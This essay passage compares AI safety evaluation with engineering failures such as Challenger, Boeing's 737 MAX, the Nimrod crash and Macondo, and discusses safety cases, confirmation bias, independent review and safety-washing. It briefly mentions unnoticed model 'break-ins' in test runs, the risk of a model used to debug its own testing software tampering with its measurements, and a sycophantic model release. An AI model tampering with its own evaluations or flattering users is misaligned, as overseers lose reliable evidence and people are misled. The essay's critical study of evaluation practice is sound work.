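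Vaughan's term has changed meaning, however. Willison uses it for organizations that ignore safety protocols and get away with it, whereas Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had followed the rules. An investigator who looked only for broken rules might clear a company that had gradually become unsafe while following all its own rules.

AI developers also collect experience much faster than NASA did. After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 test runs. If all of them had been clean, Anthropic could have been 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 47,000. After 24 safe flights, NASA could not rule out a risk of 1 in 10 with the same confidence.

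Runs count as evidence only if somebody has looked at them, and Anthropic's runs contained three break-ins that nobody had noticed. The runs also have to resemble real use, and a new model may not behave like the old one. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses took more risks, so staff who see hundreds of harmless oddities may stop worrying sooner than staff who see five. Frequent near misses probably help staff learn faster if someone checks each one against what should have happened, but probably make staff get used to them faster if someone only compares each one with near misses from the previous week.

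### Who does the checking

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff, short of time, had used the model to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own measurements this way, and said it was monitoring the risk. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) compares this to O-ring erosion, a known danger that managers had reclassified as acceptable.

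Opus 4.6's role as a checker is closer to that of Boeing's authorized representatives, who checked their own employer's aircraft, than to O-ring erosion. Erosion was damage that had already occurred, and the essay reports no sign that Opus 4.6 altered a result. The problem in both the Boeing and Anthropic cases is that the checker was not independent. Anthropic published this, so outsiders could object, whereas Aldrich was never told about Mulloy's launch constraint.

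The essay recommends Apollo's approach, in which each mission had to meet set criteria before the next could fly and NASA paused for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It claims that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule, which is too generous, because when the lunar module was late in 1968, NASA changed its plan and sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one. The essay also attributes America's success to the pause and the Soviet failure to not pausing, but one success and one failure can't establish that.

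*Reflections on safety* recommends the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which was created in 1963 after the loss of the submarine Thresher. The Navy has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. However, SUBSAFE protects the integrity of a hull, which engineers know how to test. Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, objected to a similar comparison between submarines and oil rigs in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, because one organization runs a fairly uniform fleet of submarines while many companies run very different rigs. AI development is more like the rigs, and its engineers agree much less about what a sound model looks like.

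### Borrowed terms

In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering without meeting its requirements. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, was mainly about military uses. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had written of basing a safety target on a safety case, but engineers set the target first and use the case to show that the system meets it.

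Khlaaf and Myers West also objected that developers choose their own thresholds. They cited Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, for the principle that experts should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. They contrasted vague promises not to cause "large-scale catastrophe" with the numerical levels used in safety engineering. The strictest of these requires a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

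Showing that a system met this standard would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer could run that many trials for one defined task, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess such a model's safety in the abstract.

Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "very low", but numbers alone would not solve the problem. NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and Boeing based its formal hazard rating on the assumption that a pilot would react in four seconds.

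### The Nimrod safety case

A proper safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

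Haddon-Cave described how the Nimrod safety case went wrong in a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers, and few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off as complete during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. This criticism relies little on hindsight, because the risks were unresolved when they signed.

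The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assumed this had little reason to read its safety case carefully, so many of them were probably sincere and careless. The review also mentioned "cynicism", and Haddon-Cave, who led it, said consultants often padded military safety cases to justify their invoices. A consultant could do this and still believe the aircraft was safe.

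Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to make clear that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. He thought auditors checked the process of writing a case more than its substance. But he considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly.

### Evidence against one's own claim

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had a more basic objection. She defined a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe (Leveson, 2011, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*). She and other critics warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. In an email to a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*), she argued that engineers who must follow a set process avoid this bias because they don't choose what to show the regulator.

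*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the list, said that someone had to show that the bias affects people assessing a safety case. Wilkinson answered that Britain and Australia already rely on a regulator to challenge the case rigorously. He also disputed Leveson's claim that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, because she gave no source. He cited a 2003 study in which some companies said they had first examined their operations systematically when writing a safety case.

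Wilkinson helped develop these systems, so he had some reason to defend them, but he was right to ask for evidence. His remedy depends on the regulator, though. The FAA was supposed to challenge Boeing but had delegated most of the checking to Boeing's own staff. AI developers mostly choose their own reviewers.

Leveson's alternative also has a weakness. Boeing followed a set process for rating hazards, but its engineers still had to choose a typical pilot's reaction time, so they could reach a convenient answer without breaking a rule.

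There is little evidence to settle the argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, admit in *Safety Cases* (2020) that almost nobody has tested whether safety cases make systems safer. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises but accept confirmation bias as a credible one. Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

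*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that safety case writers state each claim as something to be tested and look for challenges to it before moving on to the next. A challenge can be a rebuttal, which is evidence that the claim is false, or an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim. An independent reviewer then examines the whole case.

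At Thiokol, an author using this method could have rebutted the claim that a damaged ring would seal by citing flight 51-B, on which a damaged ring never sealed. He could also have undercut the claim by noting that the tests behind it had not measured how fast cold rubber moved. Boisjoly raised that worry the night before the launch, but the executives did not have to answer it in writing.

The psychological evidence is mixed. Giving reasons for a different result reduced hindsight bias in some experiments, but the debaters who heard the other side's arguments for an hour stayed nearly as biased as before. A biased author may also pick challenges that are easy to answer, so the independent reviewer probably matters more than the form. The method helps mainly against sincere error and less against lying, although an author who left a known test result out of a section reserved for contrary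 evidence would struggle to explain it as an oversight.

### Thresholds, dissent, corrections and access

A threshold fixed before testing helps for a similar reason. Marshall moved its limit on O-ring damage after flights had exceeded it, and BP's instructions for the Macondo pressure test did not define failure. People also judge evidence more fairly before they know which answer will suit them, as in the lawsuit experiments. But the men on the rig explained away 1,400 psi even though drillers knew that the pressure had to stay at zero. A company therefore also needs a rule about who may set a result aside, and preferably that person did not run the test. Thresholds do little against concealment, because a dishonest manager can report a pass.

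Written dissent helps most when someone between the engineer and the decision-maker is filtering out warnings, whether dishonestly or because they seem trivial. The Challenger inquiries disagreed about whether Aldrich would have stopped the launch if the engineers' objection had reached him. Ed Pierson's letter reached Boeing's directors, but he says none of them replied. A company would do better to require the decision-maker to answer in writing before going ahead. Those answers would also show later investigators how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident, a count that nobody can reconstruct for the shuttle.

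Nobody seems to have tested a dated public log of withdrawn safety claims, so the argument for one rests on cases where none existed. Marshall stopped relying on the second O-ring in 1982, but some documents still described it as a backup years later. BP never corrected its estimate of 5,000 barrels a day in its filings. With a log, someone would have had to enter the correction or knowingly leave it out, which would make concealment easier to prove. Readers could also see how often a developer's assurances had failed. But an honest developer would look worse than one that admitted nothing, and companies might make only vague promises that they would never have to withdraw. Developers would therefore have to keep such logs under common rules.

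Independent access to internal data helps against both sincere error and concealment. Boeing recorded its test pilot's ten-second reaction in six versions of a design document. An outside reviewer with access to the file could have found it, and would have had no stake in Boeing's target for pilot training. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, questioned Anthropic's position on one of its own thresholds.

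The terms of access limit what outside reviewers can find. The reviewers of OpenAI's agents could examine only one week in July. According to the Apollo essay, outside evaluators usually get days with a new model, while a European code of practice recommends at least 20 business days. The essay proposes 60. More time would not help reviewers who can't see the relevant files. Access is also not enough without independence, since at least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the ten-second result.

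### Whether safety-washing needs intent

Critics sometimes accuse AI developers of safety-washing, which means presenting work or products as safer, or more focused on safety, than they are. People disagree about whether safety-washing requires an intent to mislead.

One view is that safety-washing requires dishonesty, because "washing" suggests that somebody is covering something up. On this view, OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model was a mistake, and calling it safety-washing would accuse people of dishonesty without evidence. It would also put them in the same category as a company that hides a test result, which would give them one less reason to admit errors.

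The other answer is based on the effect on the audience. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies may be weakening safety principles "purposely or inadvertently", and that familiar terms can lead officials to approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". An official who approves a dangerous system is equally misled whether or not the company weakened the principles on purpose. The SEC took a similar approach when it penalized Boeing and Muilenburg for negligent statements without showing that they had meant to deceive. The Nimrod's safety case also gave false reassurance, though many of the people involved probably thought the aircraft was safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which people spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

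It is more useful to define safety-washing without requiring intent to deceive, because intent is so hard to prove that the word would otherwise seldom apply. But the definition needs a limit, or it would cover every safety claim that turned out to be wrong. A bridge inspector who tested every weld by the standard method and missed a hidden flaw did not exaggerate, but a colleague who copied the entries from an old certificate did, because she claimed to have made checks that she had not. By this standard, safety-washing means claiming more than the evidence supported at the time, whether through carelessness, self-deception or lying. Critics who use the word this way should say that they are not alleging a lie, since most readers will assume that they are.
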